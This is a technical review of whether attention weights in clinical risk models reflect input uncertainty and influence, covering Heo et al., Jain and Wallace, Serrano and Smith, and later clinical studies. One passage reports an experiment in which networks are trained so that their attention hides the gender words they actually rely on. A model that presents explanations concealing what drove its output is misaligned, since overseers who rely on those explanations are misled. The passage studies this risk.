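|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 7.23 | 5.03 | 4.22 |
| Stay under three days | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 2.04 | 2.74 | 1.43 |
| Cardiac condition | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 5.70 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
| Recovery from surgery | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 4.89 | 4.87 | 4.46 |
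| Pancreatic cancer | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 5.45 | 4.51 | 3.61 |
| Sepsis | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 3.05 | 2.04 | 1.78 |

Patient-specific noise raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.022 over RETAIN. These gains are about the size of the reported error margins (0.01 to 0.02), but they appeared in every task. The older stochastic attention, with weights of 0 or 1, did worse than RETAIN on all of them.

Calibration improves more clearly, though more than half of the improvement does not depend on the patient. Averaged over the six tasks, the calibration error falls from 4.7 to 3.8 with the same noise for every patient, and to 3.1 with patient-specific noise. Averaging over many random draws probably makes a network less overconfident even if the spread of each weight contains no information about the patient.

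The team also tested withholding uncertain predictions. They ran each model 30 times per patient and withheld the prediction if the standard deviation of the 30 predicted risks exceeded a threshold. RETAIN used dropout for this comparison, since its weights are otherwise fixed. With the threshold set so that 70% of all patients received a correct sepsis prediction, RETAIN gave wrong predictions for 2.51% of patients and the new model for 0.80%. A variant that also adds noise to the final prediction gave wrong predictions for 0.17%. More than four in five patients did not have sepsis, so a model can score well on this test by giving predictions only for patients who look healthy.

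On the PhysioNet data, the new model withheld 22 predictions that would have missed a death, compared with 14 for RETAIN. It withheld fewer false alarms, 7 compared with 14. These numbers are small, but a missed death is usually a worse error than a false alarm. The threshold for withholding a prediction applies to the spread of the predicted risk, so these results do not test the spread of any single attention weight.

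Heo and colleagues picked male and female patients from ten age groups and had clinicians mark the meaningful variables in each record, about 132 on average. Each record has only 36 signals, so the count must include the same signal at several times. Their model selected 87% of the marked variables and correctly left out 82% of the others, compared with 75% and 68% for RETAIN. This comparison measures whether the selected features are plausible, but it does not test whether the features whose attention weights have a wide spread are the ones clinicians would doubt.

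### Was the spread wider for missing features?

Heo and colleagues never compare the spread for measured and missing features across a dataset. The closest they come is a remark about one PhysioNet patient, whose record they examined with a physician at three consecutive checkpoints:

| Feature | Earlier checkpoints | Current checkpoint | Spread of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | Off, off | On | Very narrow |
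| Consciousness score | 15, 15 | 10 | Very narrow |
| Heart rate | 61, 64 | 57 | Wide |
| Urine output | Missing, missing | 35 | Wide |

They suggest that the attention to urine output may be an artefact of the missing entry at the previous checkpoint, and that the wide spread shows the model's uncertainty about it. They explain the wide spread for heart rate by noting that a rate of 57 lies outside the normal range but is not a definitive sign, which concerns the value's relevance. But the current urine value and every heart rate were measured, so neither wide spread in this example belongs to a missing value.

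Two further experiments could have tested the spread directly, but the team does not report whether it widened in either. In one, they added random noise to the PhysioNet data. They report that, with a cut-off of 0.01 on the attention weight, their model captured 86% of the noisy features and RETAIN captured 59%. This is some evidence that the size of a weight can respond to corrupted inputs, although corruption makes a feature less useful for prediction as well as less reliable. In the other, they raised the missing rate from 92% to 97%. The AUROC was 0.737 for their model and 0.713 for RETAIN.

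Irregular measurement makes the spread even harder to interpret. A peer reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper objected that irregular sampling, a major problem in health records, confounds the uncertainty estimate. A wide spread in the attention weight on urine output could reflect a gap in the record, an ambiguous reading or both.

### Uncertainty about a weight and uncertainty about a value

An attention weight can have a wide spread even when the input value is accurate, as with the heart rate of 57 if the monitor was working properly. If a network gives a rarely measured feature such as lactate almost no weight in any patient, that weight has a narrow spread even when the imputed lactate is far from the true value.

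Rosnati and Fortuin's sepsis model samples the missing value, whereas Heo and colleagues' model keeps the value fixed and samples the attention weight. Without a flag for missing values, Heo and colleagues' model therefore gives the weight on an imputed value the same spread as the weight on an identical measured one, just as other attention models give both values the same weight.

A display can make an imputed value look more certain than a measured one. RETAIN-style charts show contributions, which are the weights multiplied by the input value. Many designers standardise their inputs to an average of zero and then fill gaps with that average. A filled entry then contributes zero in every draw, so a chart of sampled contributions would show no spread for it.

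Training does not connect the spread to the accuracy of a value either. Heo and colleagues use variational inference, a method that normally penalises a learned distribution for moving away from a prior, a reference distribution. For the attention scores, they set the learned distribution equal to the prior, so the penalty is always zero. This leaves the objective

$$\sum_n \log p\big(y^{(n)} \mid \tilde{z}^{(n)}, x^{(n)}\big) - \lambda\,\lVert M\rVert^2$$

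The sum measures how well the network predicts each patient's outcome $y$ from randomly drawn scores $\tilde{z}$. The other term is weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small. Neither term compares $\sigma$ with the error of an input.

The prediction term by itself also favours less noise. Suppose a patient's log-odds of death are 1 in every draw. If noise instead makes them −1 in half the draws and 3 in the other half, the average stays at 1 but the loss rises:

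| Outcome | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Patient dies | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Patient survives | 1.31 | 1.68 |

A sufficiently flexible network could produce the same average weights without noise, and would fit its training data better. The spread that remains after training may still improve predictions for new patients by preventing overfitting, much as dropout does, which would explain the better test results. But noise raises the training loss most where a weight strongly affects the prediction. Noise that moves the log-odds by 1 raises the loss several hundred times as much as noise that moves them by 0.05. Training therefore does little to narrow the spread of a weight that barely affects the prediction, and a wide spread may only mean that the feature has little influence.

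A model's final risk can be well calibrated even if the spreads of its attention weights point to the wrong input as unreliable. Suppose glucose and lactate each add an independent random contribution to the log-odds, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the total at 1.58, so the distribution of predicted risks and the calibration error stay the same. But a doctor who judged reliability by the spreads would distrust lactate before the swap and glucose after it. Researchers can check an imputed value against a measurement they have hidden, but an attention weight has no true value to check its spread against.

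Calibration is a limited check even on the whole prediction. *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records* reports that model uncertainty appeared as large differences in the predictions for individual patients, and that calibration error and other population-level measures do not capture this uncertainty.

### Uncertainty in later clinical models

Later models have often estimated uncertainty for the patient's prediction as a whole. *INPREM* (2020) places a random on-off gate over each of the model's learned parameters and adds a branch that estimates noise in the data. Repeated draws give an uncertainty for each prediction. A separate table shows the doctor how much each input contributed to the prediction, but the model doesn't estimate which inputs are reliable.

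*UNITE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) combines insurance records with demographic and local public-health data. A Transformer encodes the medical codes, then a Gaussian process compares patients and produces a variance for each patient's risk. The model detected Alzheimer's disease with an F1 score of 0.841, compared with 0.824 for INPREM and 0.774 for RETAIN. The F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

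Chen and colleagues tested the variance by removing the patients with the highest variance and scoring the model on the rest. For NASH, a fatty-liver disease, removing 80% of patients raised the F1 score from 0.572 to 0.621, with a standard deviation of 0.080 between runs. The AUPRC hardly changed, from 0.609 to 0.610. For Alzheimer's disease, removing 20% raised the AUPRC from 0.856 to 0.890. The variance seems to identify some patients for whom the model is likely to be wrong, though the evidence for NASH is weak.

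*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) gives the parameters of a mortality model a mean and a variance, and tests selective prediction, in which a model withholds uncertain answers.

Other researchers have focused on explanations. *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Processes* (2020) uses stochastic attention that people can correct without retraining the network. Their corrections add a judgement about the weights that ordinary training lacks, but they are judging an input's relevance, not the accuracy of an imputed value. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, estimate the uncertainty of feature importance in critical-care models without relying on attention weights. They prioritise features with high importance and low uncertainty, so their method also measures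 importance rather than the accuracy of the input values.

The name "uncertainty-aware attention" can also refer to the opposite, where uncertainty determines the weight. *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* uses the name for a model that outlines tumours when one type of scan is missing. The model makes ten random passes, computes the variance at each point of the image and lowers the weight where the variance is high. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) describes a similar penalty for uncertain tokens in a Transformer, but its experiments leave it out.

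### Sampled attention and the error of hidden values

Chatzis and Papadoulas (2026), in *Lévy Attention*, tested a different kind of stochastic attention. Their network estimates a measurement at any requested time, such as a patient's glucose at hour 8, by attending to the recorded measurements. They hid 30% of the observed values in PhysioNet 2012 records, which gave about 66,000 test values in each of five runs, and compared several signals with the network's actual errors on them.

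Their layer scatters random points over the record, with more points near measurements that match the request, and averages the internal vectors there. The spread of the result has an exact formula, which is approximately

$$\hat{\sigma} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{disagreement}}{\text{evidence}}}$$

Evidence is the total strength of the matches, which softmax divides out. Disagreement is the attention-weighted variance of the vectors. Disagreement could help because it can differ between patients whose attention weights are the same. If the layer averaged glucose readings directly, the two patients from the Gaussian-process example, one with readings of 140 and 142 mg/dL and the other with readings of 60 and 320, could both have weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The variance of the readings would be 1 for the first patient and 16,900 for the second.

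The table gives rank correlations with the actual error, where 1 means that a signal orders the errors perfectly and 0 means no relation.

| Signal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| How evenly ordinary attention spreads its weights | 0.009 |
| Time since the same variable's last measurement | 0.019 |
| Evidence alone (less evidence, more uncertainty) | 0.067 |
| Spread over eight draws of the sampled attention | 0.113 |
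| Spread over 20 passes with dropout | 0.182 |
| Disagreement alone | 0.213 |
| Variance output trained along with the estimates | 0.487 |

The evenness of ordinary attention weights was almost unrelated to the error. Sampling the attention gave a slightly stronger correlation, and using the attended content gave a stronger one still, though at 0.213 it was weak. The comparison pools all variables, which may partly explain why elapsed time correlated so poorly with the error here, even though errors grew with the gap for each vital sign in van Rossum and colleagues' experiment.

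The best signal came from training the network to predict a variance along with each value, using a loss that penalised variances that did not match the errors. This training raised the average error of the estimates by 14.1%. When Chatzis and Papadoulas instead fitted a variance output to the already trained network, the estimates stayed the same, but the correlation was only 0.216.

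## Does a high weight show that the model relied on an input?

Chatzis and Papadoulas compared attention with the error of the estimated values. Most researchers who study attention as an explanation have instead looked at influence, meaning whether the prediction depends on the inputs with the largest weights. For imputed values, small weights matter too, because a doctor who sees a small weight on a doubtful lactate estimate may conclude that the estimate hardly affected the predicted risk. That conclusion is safe only if a small weight means a small influence.

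The dispute began in 2019 over networks that classify text, where the inputs are words. Two of the original test tasks used hospital discharge summaries.

### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Their main network uses a recurrent encoder that reads a text in both directions. For each word, the encoder produces a hidden state, an internal vector that can hold information about the whole text. The network then classifies the text from a sum of the hidden states, weighted by attention.

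They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The first, the gradient, is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the resulting rankings of words in a document using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

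Both medical tasks use MIMIC-III. The network predicts whether a discharge summary has the code for diabetes in the first task, and whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic in the second. The summaries average about 1,900 words in the first task and 2,200 in the second.

| Task and class | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, words encoded separately |
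|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, absent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, present | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anaemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Film review, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Film review, positive | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Forum post on baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Forum post on hockey | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |

The correlations for the medical tasks are modest, although they are statistically significant in nearly every summary. Long documents make even a weak correlation significant.

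Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a gold standard. They also concede that a long document contains many irrelevant words, which are ranked arbitrarily and so lower τ. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and the average τ between those two was still more than 0.2 higher than between either one and attention. *Order in the Court* (2021), a later comparison of explanation methods, found that they generally tend to disagree, so a low correlation with any one of them is weak evidence against attention.

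The last column of the table shows that attention agrees with the gradient much better in a simpler network that encodes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement, because the attention weights apply to its hidden states, which mix information from different words, while a chart shows each weight over a single word.

### Different weights, same prediction

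To test their other condition, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of each document fixed and shuffled its attention weights 100 times. Shuffling barely changed the output in many documents where one word had a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network gave much of its attention to "waste". An alternative set of weights emphasised "was" and gave the same output.

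The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two sets of weights, from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many documents, the search found alternative weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum.

The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights similar to the originals. When it predicted no diabetes, the weights could be changed almost freely with little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the predicted probability falls when those words get less weight. If the network predicts no diabetes because such words are absent, how the weight is spread over the other words matters little.

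In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the search for alternative attention weights. They argued that a network's attention weights cannot vary freely, because training adjusts the component that computes them together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and searched for alternatives separately for each document, without showing that any single trained model would produce them.

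They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only possible one. For example, if heart rate and lactate each send a signal of 1 and glucose sends 0, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 0.9, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the network used the first set, heart rate supplied most of the total, even though lactate would have done so with the second set.

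Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The table gives F1 scores from three of them, with the ordinary network for comparison.

| Network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 |
| Equal weights on all words | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 |
| Adversary: trained to use different weights | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.906 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
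| Word by word, learning its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the ordinary network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

Making the attention weights equal lowered the score by 0.069 on the diabetes task, but by less than 0.01 on two news tasks not shown here. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks, reasoning that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't require it.

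In the fourth test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights for summaries of patients without diabetes varied widely between these networks, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.

The adversary in the third row is a single network trained to match the original predictions while making its attention weights differ from the original ones. It reached an average divergence of 0.41 on diabetes and 0.48 on anaemia without losing accuracy. A coherent model with quite different attention weights therefore exists for both medical tasks, although its weights are less extreme than those from the separate searches.

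The last four rows show results from a test of whether the weights are useful outside the network that learned them. A simpler network reads each word separately and combines the words using weights supplied from elsewhere. Weights from the ordinary network helped in every task, while those from an adversary did badly on diabetes and film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter.

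That conclusion seems right, but it does not establish that a network depends on the words it weights most. The diabetes adversary in the last row used a stronger setting than the one in the third row and scored only 0.690, so its weights came from a worse model. The corresponding film-review adversary scored 0.905 in its own network, but its weights gave only 0.700 in the word-by-word network. Those weights evidently suited hidden states that combine information from several words, not the individual words. A network can therefore predict well with weights that are a poor guide to its inputs.

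Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a model, but that the adversarial models they trained should make researchers hesitate to treat it as the one faithful explanation.

### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the importance of the hidden states it receives, not of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the final layer again to see whether the decision changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

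Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, so a weight's size is some indication of its effect. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In a network that typically spread its attention over ten or fewer sentences, neither erasure changed the decision for about 84% to 90% of documents. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a document may each be enough to determine its topic.

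They then erased weights, largest first, until the decision changed, and compared this with erasing them in other orders. One order ranked weights by gradient, which is how strongly the decision responds to a small change in a weight. In every network whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. When attention covered hundreds of words, the decision often didn't change until many of the small weights had been erased too.

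The results again depended on how much the encoder mixed information between words. Decisions changed sooner during erasure when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours than when it was recurrent. With no encoder they changed sooner still, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith tested only text classification. Their comparison of erasure orders also counted only changes in the top answer, so it missed any weight that shifted the probabilities without changing that answer.

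### Networks that hide the inputs they use

If the attention an input receives can differ from its influence on the output, training might deliberately separate the two. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) penalised networks for putting attention on chosen words and checked whether the networks still used those words. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies, in data where gender was a helpful clue. The other was to identify a person's gender from a biography, which the pronouns revealed. The table shows the results for a recurrent network.

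| Training | Surgeon or physician: accuracy | Attention on gender words | Gender: accuracy | Attention on gender words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words removed | 93.3% | – | 63.3% | – |
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 50.3% | 100% | 96.8% |
| With the penalty | 96.4% | 0.08% | 100% | Practically zero |

The network identifies gender correctly only 63.3% of the time without the pronouns, so a network that is always right must be using them. Its attention weights don't show this. Three graduate students who looked at highlighted biographies from the occupation task judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none of those with the penalty.

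The method didn't always work. On a film-review task, the penalty cut the recurrent network's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, although BERT, a larger Transformer language model, stayed above 90%. Hospitals also have no reason to train a model this way, so the experiment does not show how often attention weights are misleading in normally trained models. It does prove that a model can rely completely on an input whose attention weight is close to zero.

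Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the networks could use the pronouns while giving them little attention. After training the networks on the gender task, the researchers set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent network still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly, because its encoder had already copied the pronouns' information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a network without an encoder, which could not pass information between words. In that network, training had made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset their small weights. Both effects can also occur in ordinary networks.

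### The length of the vector

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a vector, so the size of the vector matters as much as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that reaches the layer for token $j$, and $f$ is the transformation the head applies to it. They propose measuring the contribution of token $j$ by the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$.

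In a made-up clinical example, an attention head reads a measured heart rate and an imputed lactate:

| Input | Weight | Vector $f(x)$ | Length of the vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, measured | 0.7 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Lactate, imputed | 0.3 | (3.2, −2.4) | 4.0 | 1.20 |

The lactate estimate contributes more than three times as much to the head's output as the heart rate does, even though a chart of the weights would suggest that the head relied mostly on the heart rate.

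Kobayashi and colleagues found such cancelling in BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on a marker that only separates passages of text. The vectors for this marker were short, so its contribution was small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also reduces the contribution of very common words by shortening their vectors, with hardly any change in their weights.

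They also tested the measure on translation, where human annotators had marked which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, pairing words by weight alone gave an error rate of 29.8%, while weight times length gave 25.0%. Unlike most tests of attention, this one compares the results with a known answer.

A longer vector may still have less influence on the prediction than a shorter one, because later layers may not respond to vectors that point in its direction. If the final layer in the example has the coefficients (0.8, −0.6), lactate adds 1.2 to the log-odds and the heart rate adds nothing. With the coefficients (0.6, 0.8), lactate adds nothing and the heart rate adds 0.35.

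### Hidden states that mix inputs

The other mechanism needs no unusual vectors. In a minimal recurrent network, the hidden state for hour 1 is the reading $x_1$, and the hidden state for hour 2 is $x_2 + 0.9x_1$, because the network remembers most of what came before. With attention weights of 0.05 on hour 1 and 0.95 on hour 2, the weighted sum is

$$0.05\,x_1 + 0.95\,(x_2 + 0.9\,x_1) = 0.905\,x_1 + 0.95\,x_2$$

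The weight on hour 2 is 19 times the weight on hour 1, yet the two readings affect the output almost equally. Setting the weight on hour 1 to zero and giving hour 2 the full weight still leaves $x_1$ with a coefficient of 0.9, so if $x_1$ is a poor estimate, almost all of its effect remains.

RETAIN avoids part of this problem because it applies its weights to the embeddings of separate visits. Many other clinical models apply attention to hidden states that already contain information from other hours.

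Each transformer layer mixes the inputs further. In a two-layer example that ignores vector lengths, the heart-rate token takes 60% of its content from the lactate token in the first layer, while the lactate token keeps only its own. The second layer forms the prediction with a weight of 0.1 on the lactate token and 0.9 on the heart-rate token. Lactate therefore contributes $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$ of the prediction's content, but a chart of the last layer shows a weight of only 0.1 for lactate.

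Combining the heads within a layer differently can also change the ranking. If one head gives lactate a weight of 0.8 and heart rate 0.2, and another gives lactate 0, heart rate 0.7 and glucose 0.3, heart rate has the highest average weight but lactate has the highest maximum.

*Order in the Court* lists several proposed fixes. Some make attention sparse or add a training objective for individual words. Others correct the weights afterwards by removing the part that has no effect on the output or by taking vector length into account, as Kobayashi and colleagues do.

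Some designers still present plain attention weights as explanations. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) predict which laws apply to a court case and treat the sentences with the highest weights as those "most responsible" for the prediction. Their network encodes each sentence separately, so each weight refers to a single sentence, but later layers can still amplify or cancel that sentence's contribution.

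### What the mathematics shows for one layer

Experiments alone could not settle how attention relates to other explanations, so Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the relation for a small Transformer with a single attention layer followed by a linear one. With one head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the input vector $e_t$ of token $t$ is

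$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^{T}W_\ell^{T} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^{T}q\right]$$

Here $v_t$ is the token's value vector and $q$ is the query used for the prediction. $W_v$ produces the values, $W_k$ produces the keys, which have length $d$, and $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token while its weight stays the same. The second is the effect of the resulting change in its weight, which matters when the token's value vector differs from the weighted average of the value vectors. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, so their gradients left out the second effect.

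The attention weight multiplies the whole expression for the gradient, which explains why attention and gradients correlate at all. A token with zero weight therefore has zero gradient in this model. But the model has no encoder and no second layer to mix the tokens, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to deeper networks.

A chart of attention weights leaves out the terms in brackets, which depend on the final layer and can be negative. A softmax weight is always positive, so it cannot show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

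Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words from a text, records the predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them. For long texts in which no word repeats, and again with one head, the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\,\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\big)$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a removed word. If the final layer cancels the word's value vector, so that $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the word's own weight drops out however large it is. Lopardo and colleagues count this in LIME's favour.

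The formula also shows that the result depends on the placeholder. In clinical data, a natural way to remove a value is to replace it with the average. If software had already filled in a missing value with the average, the replacement changes nothing, and the method measures no influence, regardless of how the true value would have affected the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbation offer more insight than attention weights alone, but they don't consider any method fully satisfactory.

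### Changing attention in language models

Since 2019, many researchers have turned from reading attention weights to changing parts of a model and observing what happens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch off whole attention heads. One team removed 79% of the 48 heads in a translation model and lost no more than 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard translation score with a maximum of 100. In another experiment, suppressing 32 heads that researchers had linked to toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. Attention heads can therefore have a strong and specific influence, but switching one off removes its vectors as well as its weights, so these experiments don't show that the weights alone reveal that influence.

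Kadem and Zheng describe the weaknesses of such tests. Two heads may do the same job, so that removing either one changes little but removing both does damage. Other heads may become active only once a head is missing. Switching off a head can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so a failure may reflect that state rather than the head's normal role. Their review is less dependable on the earlier dispute. For instance, it credits Serrano and Smith with comparing the heads of BERT, a model they did not test.

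Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the weights themselves. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a language model to keep track of earlier text. If attention to these tokens does the work, more of it should help. They added a bonus to the tokens' scores before the softmax and first confirmed that the weights had changed. In the two models for which they give figures, the average weight on these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 and from 0.0112 to 0.0139, increases of 16% and 24%. Then they checked performance:

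| Model | Effect of the extra attention | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement | 10 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 percentage points worse | 2 |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances and 1.5 worse at longer ones, about zero overall | 5 |

Adding new commas at likely clause boundaries did help compared with adding random words. In GPT-2, the probability of a target word 80 tokens away fell by 0.007 with added commas and by 0.029 with added random words, though the random words also went in different places from the commas. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive.

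The experiment fairly tests a specific prediction, which failed in three of the four models and held only at short distances in the fourth. But the null results have three weaknesses. The team confirmed the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern tokens much further away. The average weight rose by less than 0.003 in absolute terms. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the models had not learned to work with the altered weights.

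In Dangal and Shakya's comparison of two models, the one that kept more attention did better. Attention had faded by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT found the right fact among distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what the fading of attention would predict, but their own figures match that prediction.

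### A low weight on a doubtful value

None of these experiments used imputed values, and researchers have had to test clinical time series separately. But the mechanisms are general, so a doubtful value with a low weight can still affect a prediction. An encoder may have copied it into other hidden states, an earlier layer may have passed it on, or its vector may be long enough to offset the low weight.

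Small weights can also add up. A 48-hour record with 17 features has 816 entries, and at the average missing rate in Liu and colleagues' data, about 555 of them are imputed. If the ten largest weights are 0.03 each and all fall on measured values, and the other 806 entries share the rest equally, each imputed value has a weight below 0.001. A chart of the ten largest weights would then show only measured values, even though the imputed values together receive 48% of the attention.

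A bad estimate can even cause a low weight. Attention scores usually depend on the input's value, so a network may give little weight to a normal lactate and a lot to a high one. In the following example, heart rate and glucose each have an attention score of 1, and their signals are 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The network adds the weighted signals to a constant of −2 to get the log-odds of death.

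| | Lactate filled with the average | True lactate, dangerously high |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | −1 | 3 |
| Attention weight | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Signal | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted risk | 14% | 41% |

The wrong estimate of lactate lowered the predicted risk by 27 percentage points because it led the network to give lactate little weight. Yet the model seems not to have relied on the estimate when judged by its weight, which is only 0.06, or by the erasure test, in which removing it would move the predicted risk from 14.0% to 14.2%.

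A hospital could test whether a doubtful value matters by replacing it with other plausible values for that patient and rerunning the whole model, letting the attention weights change as they would in normal use. To ensure a value has no effect, designers have to block it everywhere it could enter the calculation, much as the two masks in NITROGEN stop a missing feature from exchanging information with the others.

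## How well do attention explanations hold up in clinical models?

Since 2020, several groups have tested attention explanations on patient data. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but most of their results are compatible because the groups tested different properties on different kinds of network. One group retrained the same network many times, found that the weights for individual patients changed, and called attention unreliable. Another found that erasing a model's largest weights ruins its forecasts, while erasing the smallest has no effect. A third found that explanations built partly from attention outperform most alternatives.

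### Do retrained networks agree?

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM, a common recurrent network, with an attention layer. Each version started from different random numbers, so training produced different models. The tasks were to predict death and to sort patients into severity groups. For individual patients, the attention scores differed significantly between versions. Yadav and Subbian also inspected the weights and saw that the versions did not consistently focus on the same pairs of feature and time, such as heart rate at hour 6. They conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions based on such data.

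Wiegreffe and Pinter had found similar variation in eight networks that read discharge summaries. Neither result proves that the weights of any one network are unfaithful. Suppose three versions of a network read a patient's systolic and mean blood pressure, which carry nearly the same information. Each version multiplies each reading's attention weight by a learned signal and adds up the products.

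| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure: weight × signal | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Mean pressure: weight × signal | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three versions make the same prediction. A and B have opposite weights, but both sets are faithful because A relies on systolic pressure and B on mean pressure. C has the same weights as B but relies on systolic pressure, so its weights are misleading. Comparing weights across versions can't distinguish faithful weights from misleading ones. Researchers would have to change each version's inputs and see which inputs affect its prediction.

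Agreement among the 1,000 versions would not prove that their attention weights are faithful either. If every version's encoder copied the whole record into the hidden state for the last hour, all of them could put most of their weight on that hour, no matter which earlier readings had determined the prediction.

When attention weights differ between random initializations of the same model, this weakens claims about the patient more than claims about the network. A doctor who sees a large weight on a lactate value may conclude that lactate matters for this patient, or that the value is trustworthy. Models like DATA-GRU impute missing values before the network runs, so the error in an imputed lactate does not depend on the network's initialization. If the weight on that lactate changes with the initialization, then in at least some versions of the model the weight does not measure the value's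 reliability.

Averaging the attention weights from many versions of a model would give a stable number. If the weight on lactate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 versions has a standard error of 0.003. But a hospital normally runs one version, and the average may not be close to the weight in any single version.

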